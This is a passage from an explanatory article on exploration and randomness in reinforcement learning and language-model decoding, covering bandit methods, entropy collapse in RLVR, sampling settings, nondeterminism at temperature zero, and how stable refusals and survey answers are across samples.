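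Unlike either of these methods, Thompson sampling takes account of how much evidence the agent has, because the agent acts on a random draw from its beliefs. If an arm has had s successes and f failures, the usual belief about its success rate is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. The agent draws one plausible rate for each arm and pulls the arm with the higher draw. The distributions get narrower as evidence accumulates, so the agent's choices become less random without anyone having to choose a schedule. After 10 pulls of each arm, with 6 and 5 successes, the agent chooses the arm with fewer successes about a third of the time. After 100 pulls of each, with 60 and 50 successes, it does so about 8% of the time, and after 1,000 of each, with 600 and 500, about three times in a million.

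Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods explore without any randomness. A standard version gives each arm the score

score = success rate so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The agent always pulls the arm with the highest score. The added term is large for arms with few pulls, so an arm can earn a pull either by paying well or by being little known. If the agent's estimates are accurate, the worse arm gets about 250 of the first 1,000 pulls but only about 2,500 of the first million, which costs 250 successes.

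UCB supports Yudkowsky's view that a designer who knows why noise helps can often do without it. Noise helps here because some arms are little known, and UCB accounts for that directly. But randomness doesn't make Thompson sampling worse. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any method that does well on all problems of this kind must, in the long run, lose at least some multiple of ln t successes over t pulls. For these two arms the multiple is about 4.9, or roughly 68 successes in a million pulls, and Thompson sampling approaches this limit. Thompson sampling also copes better with delayed results. If a website has to serve 100 visitors before it learns how any of them responded, plain UCB shows all 100 the same page, while Thompson sampling divides them between the pages that might be best.

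### Walking near a cliff

In a bandit problem, a random pull wastes at most one turn. In other tasks, a random move can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another, so the best route may depend on how often the agent moves at random. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Every move earns a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start.

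Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods, both with epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1. After each move, both adjust the score of that move towards a target:

Q-learning: target = reward + score of the best next move

SARSA: target = reward + score of the next move the agent actually makes

The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while the route along the top row takes 17. An agent that moves in a random one of four directions 10% of the time has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each square beside the cliff. Over ten such squares, the chance of at least one fall is about 22%. Taking the top row adds only four moves and avoids this risk.

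SARSA learns the detour because its updates include random steps off the edge, which lower the scores of the squares beside the cliff. Q-learning also records that stepping off is bad, but this doesn't affect its score for walking along the edge, because its target includes only the best next move. It therefore learns the shortest route, but random steps keep taking it over the edge during training, so it collects less reward than SARSA.

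If the designers turn off the noise after training, Q-learning does better, with a total penalty of 13 against SARSA's 17. If they reduce ε gradually during training, both methods end up on the shortest route. The two agents had the same reward and the same amount of noise throughout. SARSA learned the longer route because that route was better while the agent's actions were noisy. Someone who saw only the finished agent, with the noise turned off, might wrongly conclude that it had a different objective.

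### Twenty correct moves in a row

Epsilon-greedy and softmax agents make a fresh random choice at every step. This works badly when the reward lies at the end of a long sequence. Suppose an agent has to make 20 correct left-or-right moves in a row before any reward. Until it succeeds once, it has no reason to prefer either direction, and the chance of guessing the whole sequence is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. At one attempt per second, the first success would take 12 days on average, or 34 years if the sequence had 30 moves.

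Independent random moves tend to cancel each other out. An agent that steps left or right at random 100 times typically ends up about 10 steps from where it began, so it spends most of its time in places it has already visited.

Noise that stays fixed for a whole episode, such as parameter noise, avoids this. If the correct sequence is 20 moves to the right, a single change to the weights that favours "right" everywhere produces the whole sequence, and about half of the changes that favour one direction everywhere will favour "right". A Thompson sampling agent that draws one belief and plans a whole trip around it is consistent in the same way. However, this consistency helps only if the solution has a pattern that a small change to the network can produce. If the 20 correct moves follow no pattern, the chance that a fixed random rule gets all of them right is again one in a million.

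Evolution strategies use parameter noise as the whole learning method. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round they made 30 copies of a model, added different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies' answers. They then updated the original model:

new weights = old weights + (α/N) × sum of Zₙεₙ

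Here εₙ is the noise added to copy n, Zₙ is how many standard deviations that copy scored above or below the average, N is the number of copies and α sets the step size. The original moves towards noise that helped and away from noise that hurt. Each copy always chose its most likely next token, so differences in score came only from the weights. Storing the noise for billions of weights would take a lot of memory, so the program kept only the seeds and regenerated the noise when needed.

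Qiu and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters solved 10.0% of the puzzles before training, 32.5% after the best standard reinforcement learning run, and 60.5% after evolution strategies. Evolution strategies scored highest on all seven models, although the margin on the smallest Llama model was only 16.8% to 14.5%. The team tuned the rival methods separately for each model but used one setting for evolution strategies throughout, so the comparison did not favour evolution strategies.

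The result is surprising because earlier theory, which the paper cites, suggested that the amount of exploration needed with parameter noise grows with the square of the number of parameters. In the same theory, the amount needed with action noise grows with the fourth power of the task's length, which favours parameter noise on long tasks. Results on one kind of puzzle can't show which effect is usually larger, but they do show that a language model can learn from rewards without randomness in its choice of words. The paper also reports that results varied less from run to run than with reinforcement learning, even though every weight received noise in every round.

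### AlphaGo Zero

Designers can also use noise in training and remove most of it when performance matters. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by a neural network that gave every legal move a probability.

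In practice games, the designers added noise at two points. First, they blended the network's probabilities for the current move with random numbers, weighted 75% to 25%. The random part usually put most of its weight on a few moves, so the program simulated some moves it would otherwise have skipped. If such a move turned out badly in simulation, the program switched to simulating others, so the noise affected which moves it simulated more than which it played. Second, for the first 30 moves of the game, the program chose each move with probability proportional to the number of simulations it had received. If one move had received 800 of the 1,600 simulations, the program played it half the time.

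In matches, AlphaGo Zero always played the move with the most simulations. The designers also used this rule when they tested a new version of the network, which replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games. The noise in practice games had little direct effect on what the network learned, because the network was trained to predict the share of simulations each move received, not which move the random draw had picked. Its main lasting effect was to give the network a wider range of positions to learn from.

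### Entropy bonuses

In all these examples, the agent's objective contains only reward, and the noise comes on top. With an entropy bonus, designers put randomness into the objective itself. The agent maximises

expected sum of (reward + α × entropy of the policy)

over all the steps of the task, where α sets how much entropy is worth compared with reward.

For a single decision, this objective leads to the softmax rule. Moving a little probability onto an action changes the total at a rate of (score of the action) − α ln(its probability) − α. At the best policy, this rate must be the same for all actions, since otherwise shifting probability from one action to another would raise the total. Score − α ln(probability) is therefore the same for every action, so each probability is proportional to exp(score/α), where α is the temperature.

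The delivery robot's routes score 2, 1 and 0. At α = 1, the softmax policy has an expected reward of 1.58 and an entropy bonus of 0.83 (the earlier table's 1.20 bits, converted to natural logarithms), for a total of 2.41. The total is 2.00 for always taking the corridor and 2.10 for choosing evenly among the routes. In a task with many steps, the scores also include future entropy bonuses, so the agent favours places where it will still have several good options.

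Designers who add an entropy bonus change the agent's objective, because the agent is then rewarded for randomness as well as for its task. Even a perfectly trained agent gives up some task reward to act more randomly, and the robot gives up 0.42 per trip.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that the agent gets some protection in return. One of their examples has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. Suppose an adversary can see the policy, but not its random draws, and can change the rewards to any x and y for which

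exp(2 − x) + exp(1 − y) ≤ 2

This lets the adversary cut one reward by up to 0.69, but only by raising the other. An agent that always takes the first action is then guaranteed only 1.31 on average, and an agent that chooses each action half the time is guaranteed 1.50. The softmax policy takes the first action 73% of the time and guarantees 1.62. The adversary's best reply to this policy makes both actions worth the same. As in rock-paper-scissors, randomness helps because the opponent responds to the policy.

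Their result for changes in the environment, such as a new obstacle, has more conditions. To be safe against these changes, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic version of the reward, and computing that version generally requires knowing how unpredictable the environment is in each state. Eysenbach and Levine also found that the protection appeared only when α was fairly large. An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proved that for any set of possible rewards, some reward function exists for which training with an entropy bonus gives the most robust policy. The proof builds that reward function from the robust policy itself, which limits the result's usefulness.

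The experiments fit the theory. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to put a peg in a hole, and the researchers then searched for the worst direction to shift the hole. With small shifts, agents trained with and without the bonus both succeeded almost every time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, only the agent trained with the bonus kept succeeding. With larger shifts, neither did. The agent trained with the bonus had learned many routes to the hole, and some still worked after the hole moved.

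Adding noise to an ordinary agent did not have the same effect as training with the bonus. In a navigation task with penalised areas near the start, the agent trained with the bonus moved almost without randomness past those areas and more randomly once clear of them. It often got round an obstacle the researchers added later. The ordinary agent with added noise sometimes got round it too, but also strayed into the penalised areas.

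### Entropy collapse in language models

When a language model trains on verifiable rewards, it explores by sampling different answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question and a verifier marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). An answer's advantage is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 get the same mark, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

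The variety in the answers tends to disappear unless training counteracts this. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a GRPO run in which entropy fell quickly and the answers to some questions became nearly identical. The model scored 30% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, while DeepSeek's model, trained from the same starting point, scored 47%.

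Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found this pattern, which researchers call entropy collapse, across a large number of runs. According to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025), the experiments covered 11 models. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total, and the models made 76% of their eventual gains in the same period. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between entropy H and test performance R with

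R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and data. When H is small, exp(H) is close to a straight line, so performance rises roughly in proportion to the entropy used up. At H = 0 it reaches its ceiling of b − a.

Entropy falls because the model mostly gets rewards for answers it already favours. Suppose it gives one approach to a problem a probability of 80% and another 20%, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. A training step that favours the likelier approach might raise that approach's probability to 87%, which lowers the entropy to 0.56 bits. An equal step towards the other approach would reduce the likelier one to 71% and raise the entropy to 0.87 bits. Cui and colleagues showed that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between an action's probability and its advantage. In their runs, this covariance was positive most of the time, so entropy kept falling.

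*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that expected entropy fell even when every answer received a reward of −1, which ought to spread the probabilities out because it penalises likely answers most often. For example, suppose two options each have a probability of 50%, and an update is equally likely to move them to 60/40 or 40/60. The average probabilities stay the same, but entropy can fall in this way because both outcomes have lower entropy than 50/50. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed updates from rewards unrelated to correctness and found that, without limits on update size, expected entropy rises once one of two options has a probability above about 82%.

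### Does low entropy stop progress?

Cui and colleagues' curve doesn't prove that the loss of entropy stops the improvement. A model that has learned everything it can from its training questions will also have low entropy and flat scores. Chen and colleagues found that performance could improve whether entropy rose or fell, and that a model could settle into low entropy on hard questions without getting better. They concluded that entropy does not determine performance.

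*BODHI* (2026) tested whether models trained with verifiable rewards lose useful alternatives or only bad ones. It sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points in a chain of reasoning and grouped them by meaning. In all four model families, models trained with verifiable rewards had probabilities more concentrated across these groups than models trained by distillation (imitating another model's output). Some of this concentration is desirable, because a better model gives less probability to invalid steps. But when the experimenters blocked all invalid moves in a maze task, the model trained with verifiable rewards did worse than the distilled one, although it had been more accurate before. It seems to have been exploring fewer of the valid routes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the further entropy fell, the less well the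 models' confidence matched their accuracy.

Entropy collapse can do harm, but a fall in entropy alone is not enough to diagnose it. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, looks for a sustained fall in entropy together with a plateau in reward. When both occur, the designers return to a version of the model from before the collapse and resume training with a larger entropy bonus and smaller learning steps. They don't use a strong bonus from the start because early training already contains plenty of exploration, and more would disrupt the successful behaviour the model is starting to learn.

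### Keeping entropy up

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) and *STARE* (2026) both report that raising the sampling temperature only delays the collapse. This may be because, under the softmax rule, further training can widen the differences between scores until they cancel out the higher temperature.

A fixed entropy bonus also has a poor record. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), citing Cui and colleagues, judges it insufficient, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) calls the coefficient notoriously hard to tune. *Scaling Up RL* also tried switching the bonus on and off to hold entropy near a target. This helped, but the results were sensitive to the choice of target too.

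*DAPO*'s remedy changes a limit that GRPO places on each update. Normally, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20% in relative terms. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then reach only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the rule holds back unlikely tokens but not very likely ones. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%, a change called Clip-Higher. A token that starts at 1% and hits the limit every time now needs 16 rounds to reach 50%, instead of 22. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 20%, because loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

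Clip-Higher raised entropy, but it accounts for only a small part of *DAPO*'s improvement on AIME from 30% to 50%. *DAPO* added its techniques one at a time, and Clip-Higher raised the score from 36% to 38%. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing questions that the model got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. These figures depend on the order in which the techniques were added, but they suggest that having questions with mixed results mattered more than raising entropy in general.

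Cui and colleagues aimed at the few tokens with the highest covariance between probability and advantage, which do most to reduce entropy. One of their methods, Clip-Cov, leaves some of these tokens out of the update. The other, KL-Cov, penalises large changes to their probabilities. The team published average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation of a training library:

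| Training method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Late in training, entropy was more than ten times as high with KL-Cov as with plain GRPO, and KL-Cov scored higher on every benchmark. The other remedies had mixed results. On the larger model, Clip-Higher gained 14 points on AIME 2024 but lost 7 on MATH-500, an easier test. The figures come from the inventors of two of the methods, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

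Entropy can also change as a side effect of technical choices. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the number format used in the calculations affects entropy. *QeRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, MIT and other institutions, uses a similar effect of quantisation. Storing each weight in 4 bits causes rounding errors, which flatten the model's next-token probabilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rounding to the NVFP4 format lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 76.3% to 73.4% before training. After training, the rounded model scored 88.5%, compared with 88.1% for a 16-bit model trained in the same way.

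Exploration should shrink as the model learns, but rounding errors stay the same throughout training. The designers therefore added random noise that faded during training, much as a bandit agent's ε does, and the score rose to 90.8%. The paper credits these gains to the extra entropy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model scored 86.4% and 85.0% with two other 4-bit formats, below the 16-bit version.

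### Too much entropy

High entropy can also be a sign of trouble. *DAPO* reports an unhealthy rise in both entropy and answer length before a change in how training weighted long answers. Until then, gibberish and repetition in those answers received too little penalty. A model that writes nonsense in many different ways has high entropy, but it can learn little from that variety.

In language models that act over many steps, entropy can rise instead of collapsing. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports on small models trained to carry out household tasks in a text world, shop on a simulated website and search for information. Entropy typically stayed under control at first, then rose sharply after the reward had levelled off. In the shopping task, one model's reward dropped abruptly after the rise. This order is consistent with the extra randomness causing the drop, but some other fault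 in training could have caused both.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide based on training logs, describes failures with and without entropy control. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, and the guide concludes that entropy alone is not enough. In a run with Clip-Cov, the model did well in early tests, but its answers later became drastically shorter.

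## Random sampling when a language model answers or acts

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities. A separate program, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text. All the deliberate randomness is in the decoder. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the scoring is ordinary arithmetic and gives the same result every time if the model, the text and the computing conditions stay the same.

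In the example, a customer support agent is handling a refund dispute. It has four possible next tokens, each of which starts a different action: looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question or denying the request. The tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1. The first three rows of the table give the probabilities at three temperatures, and the last three show common ways of shortening the list of candidate tokens.

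| Setting | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Temperature 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 76% | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 65% | 21% | 14% | 0 |
| Temperature 1, min-p of 0.3 | 76% | 24% | 0 | 0 |

The decoder draws a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 to choose an action. At temperature 1, the model looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 and escalates the case if it is from 0.637 to 0.839. Out of 1,000 customers with the same complaint, the model would deny the requests of about 19, although denial has by far the lowest score.

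Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to at least p. Here the first two tokens reach only 84%, so top-p also keeps the third token. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.3, the cut-off is 19%, and escalation is kept because it is just above that.

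The three methods respond differently when the probabilities change. At temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2, top-k keeps two tokens every time, top-p keeps two, three and three, and min-p keeps one, two and three. These counts apply when the decoder applies the temperature before shortening the list. If it shortens the list first, min-p keeps only two tokens at a temperature of 2.

Shortening the list of candidate tokens matters more when the vocabulary is as large as a real model's. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a million, the decoder has a 5% chance of picking one of them at each step.

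### Why designers sample at all

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. A model using it would look up the order every time, which seems better than occasionally denying a refund by chance. In longer text, however, it can get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the phrase more likely to come next and the decoder never takes a less likely token. Holtzman and colleagues described this repetition in 2020 in the language models of the time, and proposed top-p sampling as a remedy.

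Newer models can still get stuck in loops under greedy decoding, at least when engineers compress them heavily. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its weights cut to 2 bits. With greedy decoding, 28.8% of its answers contained loops, compared with 18.0% when sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Sampling also raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and made the average answer 29% shorter. It made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model that the same compression had damaged more severely. That model got only 16–17% of answers right with either method, and nearly all its answers looped or ran to the length limit.

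Designers also sample to get different attempts to compare. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, and its other attempts all give the same wrong answer. A majority vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time. A checker that can recognise a correct solution does better, because at least one of the five attempts is correct 99% of the time. If the model succeeds in only 40% of attempts, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt, but the checker still finds a solution 92% of the time. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, so it helps only when that answer is correct.

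*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that accuracy levelled off as the number of attempts at the same temperature grew, leaving some questions unsolved, and that models solved different hard problems at different temperatures. According to *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), earlier work had found substantial gains just from spreading the attempts evenly over a range of temperatures, but most practical applications still use only one.

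Sampling does not make a language model a source of fair random choices, because the decoder draws from the model's probabilities, which may be very uneven. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of cases. When the request ruled out 42, it chose 37 about half the time. Asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. Five other model families also had favourite numbers. A designer who wants an agent to play rock-paper-scissors unpredictably should therefore give it a random number generator.

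### Temperature, min-p and accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues introduced the min-p sampling method in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and claimed that it produced better and more varied text than other methods. The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the original paper's data and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim.

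A reanalysis of the human ratings of min-p sampling found that the original analysis had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total. In 12 comparisons of min-p with plain sampling and top-p, covering quality and variety at three temperatures, min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. The original paper had instead pooled all its settings into one test, including a setting in which top-p had a badly chosen value of p. In response, the original researchers ran a new study with human readers. Min-p again did better than the other methods in some conditions, but only in those where every method scored worse than it did elsewhere.

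Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models of various families and sizes on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, at 31 temperatures. They tried the same number of settings for each sampling method, because a method looks better when its best result is chosen from more tries. Min-p then did about as well as the others. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p came out ahead on 2 of 12 models. Min-p's inventors also withdrew a claim about how many software projects had adopted it. This evidence suggests that min-p's advantage at ordinary temperatures is small or absent, but not that it does harm.

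*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) helps explain when shortening the list of candidate tokens is useful. It compared 13 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points, and the other seven lost at most 10. Every method of shortening the list improved the accuracy of those six models at 1.3, but none beat plain sampling for the other seven at 0.7 or 1.0. A designer can therefore test a model with plain sampling first, and skip comparing methods if raising the temperature does not reduce accuracy much.

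Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 often has too small an effect on accuracy to measure. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked four models 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge at both temperatures, and the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at 12 temperatures in this range. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. The other four did worse as the temperature rose if they answered without reasoning first, but one of them, gpt-oss:20b, did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned first.

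In a small test, one temperature can look best by chance. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 31.4%, 32.1%, 32.1% and 29.5% at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and takes the peak in the middle as a sign that some randomness helps with mathematics. Each figure comes from 156 answers, so the peak is only one correct answer above the result at temperature 0. Chance alone typically moves a score by 3 or 4 percentage points in a sample this size.

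### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Identical requests often get different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the decoder always takes the top token. This happens because computers store a limited number of digits and round the rest, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

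A common explanation for why a language model's answers vary even without random sampling was that graphics chips add numbers on many cores at once, and the cores finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, argues that this can't be the main cause, because such a chip gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times. The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the cores busy. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so other users' requests can affect the answer one user gets.

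Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, and 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" while eight said "New York City". Both are true, but the model generates each token from the text before it, so the difference can affect everything that follows.

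The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. He rewrote the model's three kinds of calculation that involve long sums. In one of them, the old software might split 1,000 items into four equal parts to occupy four groups of cores, but use a different number of parts on a busier server. The new version always splits the items into pieces of 256, with a shorter one at the end. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after further work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this method.

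Calculating in a fixed order removes the effect of traffic, but another chip or software version may still round differently. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) reports that when the batch size and the type and number of chips changed, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. The paper proposes storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which makes the rounding errors much smaller.

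Rounding can also destabilize training. In RLVR, one program usually generates the model's answers and another updates its weights, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for each token. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for this difference. Training went smoothly with a standard correction, and also when the two programs' probabilities matched exactly, though the lab ran each version only once.

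Many users of reasoning models can't set the temperature to zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran the reasoning models on the providers' defaults, noting that such models have no temperature setting for users to change. People who run an open model such as gpt-oss on their own computers can still set the temperature.

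### How often a decision changes

A model's average score can stay nearly the same while its individual answers change. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested models that return a choice and its probability instead of written text, running the same 1,273 questions three times. One model, JEV, scored 88.3%, 88.0% and 88.1%, but its answers varied between runs on 1.9% of the questions. Among the 13 models, this share ranged from 0% to 7.7%.

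Researchers can study such models more closely because their probabilities are visible. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent five of them the same 50 comparisons twice, asking which of two answers was better. Four models made the same choice both times in every comparison, and the fifth did so in 96% of them. The probabilities changed by 0.007 to 0.039 on average, and by 0.111 at most. A change of 0.04 can reverse a choice with a probability of 0.52, but not one with a probability of 0.90.

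Changes are more common when a model writes its answer with sampling. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label varied across the five seeds.

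| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

These figures count a request as unstable if even one of its five answers differs, so they understate how consistent the models are from one answer to the next. A model that refuses a request 95% of the time has about a 23% chance of giving at least one different answer in five tries. For Llama, a single answer agreed with the majority of the five in 90.3% of cases at a temperature of 1 and in 98.7% at zero.

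Some of the label changes came from the judge. Larsen found that when a model gave exactly the same text with all five seeds at a temperature of zero, the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 such requests for Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 for Llama. The way partial help is counted also matters. Across all 20 settings, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did when partial help counted as refusal. The models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

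### A changed value or a close call?

A language model may refuse a request and then grant it on the second try because its tokens are drawn at random. Its parameters are the same both times, and so are its probabilities for the first token, apart from rounding. The different answer shows only that the model gave both answers some probability, not that its values have changed.

The two probabilities are often close. Copyright requests were by far the least stable in Larsen's test. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of 20 answers agreed. Models helped fully in 46% of their answers to these requests, and it isn't obvious that reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable by the same standard. This difference suggests that sampling changes answers mainly in unclear cases and doesn't disrupt a model's values in general.

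Not every reversal is between options with similar scores, though. At a temperature of 1, the support agent denies a refund 2% of the time because the decoder sometimes picks an option that the model scores far below the others. Temperature also affects how close a decision looks. With the same four scores, the agent looks up the order 87% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but less than half the time at 2.

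A reasoning model can also reach different decisions depending on how its reasoning begins. An early random token may lead it to consider one side of a question first, and later tokens build on that. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, trained a program to predict a model's final choice from its written reasoning, and the program was right 85% of the time. This is consistent with random draws in the reasoning settling the choice, but the reasoning might instead reflect a preference the model had from the start. Between 90% and 97% of the models' choices stayed the same when reasoning was switched on.

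In surveys of model values, an apparent opinion can be an artifact of the decoding method. Suppose a model has a 55% probability of agreeing with a statement. Greedy decoding produces "agree" every time, so the model seems to hold a firm view, while sampling shows that it is nearly evenly divided. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put World Values Survey questions to models in three languages and compared the answers with those of people in five countries. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling significantly affected the results, as did asking for reasoning before the answer. He recommends dozens of samples per question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also treats such measurements of cultural alignment as unreliable.

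Temperature does not always matter in these tests. *GYROval* compared zero with the temperature each vendor recommends, and found no significant difference for any of its 11 models. So a survey can be stable, but its designers have to check. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asks each question five times at a temperature of 0.2 and calculates

consistency = number of runs with the most common answer ÷ number of runs

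Five runs can show whether a model's answer is firm or varies, but they are too few to show that a value has changed. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, ten samples will split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. A hundred samples would split 70–30 or more unevenly less than once in 10,000 tries. A shift in the probabilities of the answers would be evidence of a changed value if it were measured with many samples and several wordings, for example before and after further training.

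### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

In an agent, a sampled token can become an action, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file. Two agents with the same average success can then be very different to work with. Suppose one agent succeeds in 80% of runs on every task, and another always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Researchers tell them apart with two measures:

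pass@k = chance that at least one of k runs succeeds

pass^k = chance that all k runs succeed

With five runs, the first agent has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33%. The second scores 80% on both.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were 165 general research questions from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer service cases from another called τ-bench. They had excluded 24 of the 50 original airline cases because other researchers had found errors in them. To measure consistency, they took each task's success rate p over the five runs and averaged

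(2p − 1)²

over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five on every task scores 0.36. One that always succeeds or always fails on any given task scores 1, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent is good at its job, or that it pursues the goal its designers wanted.

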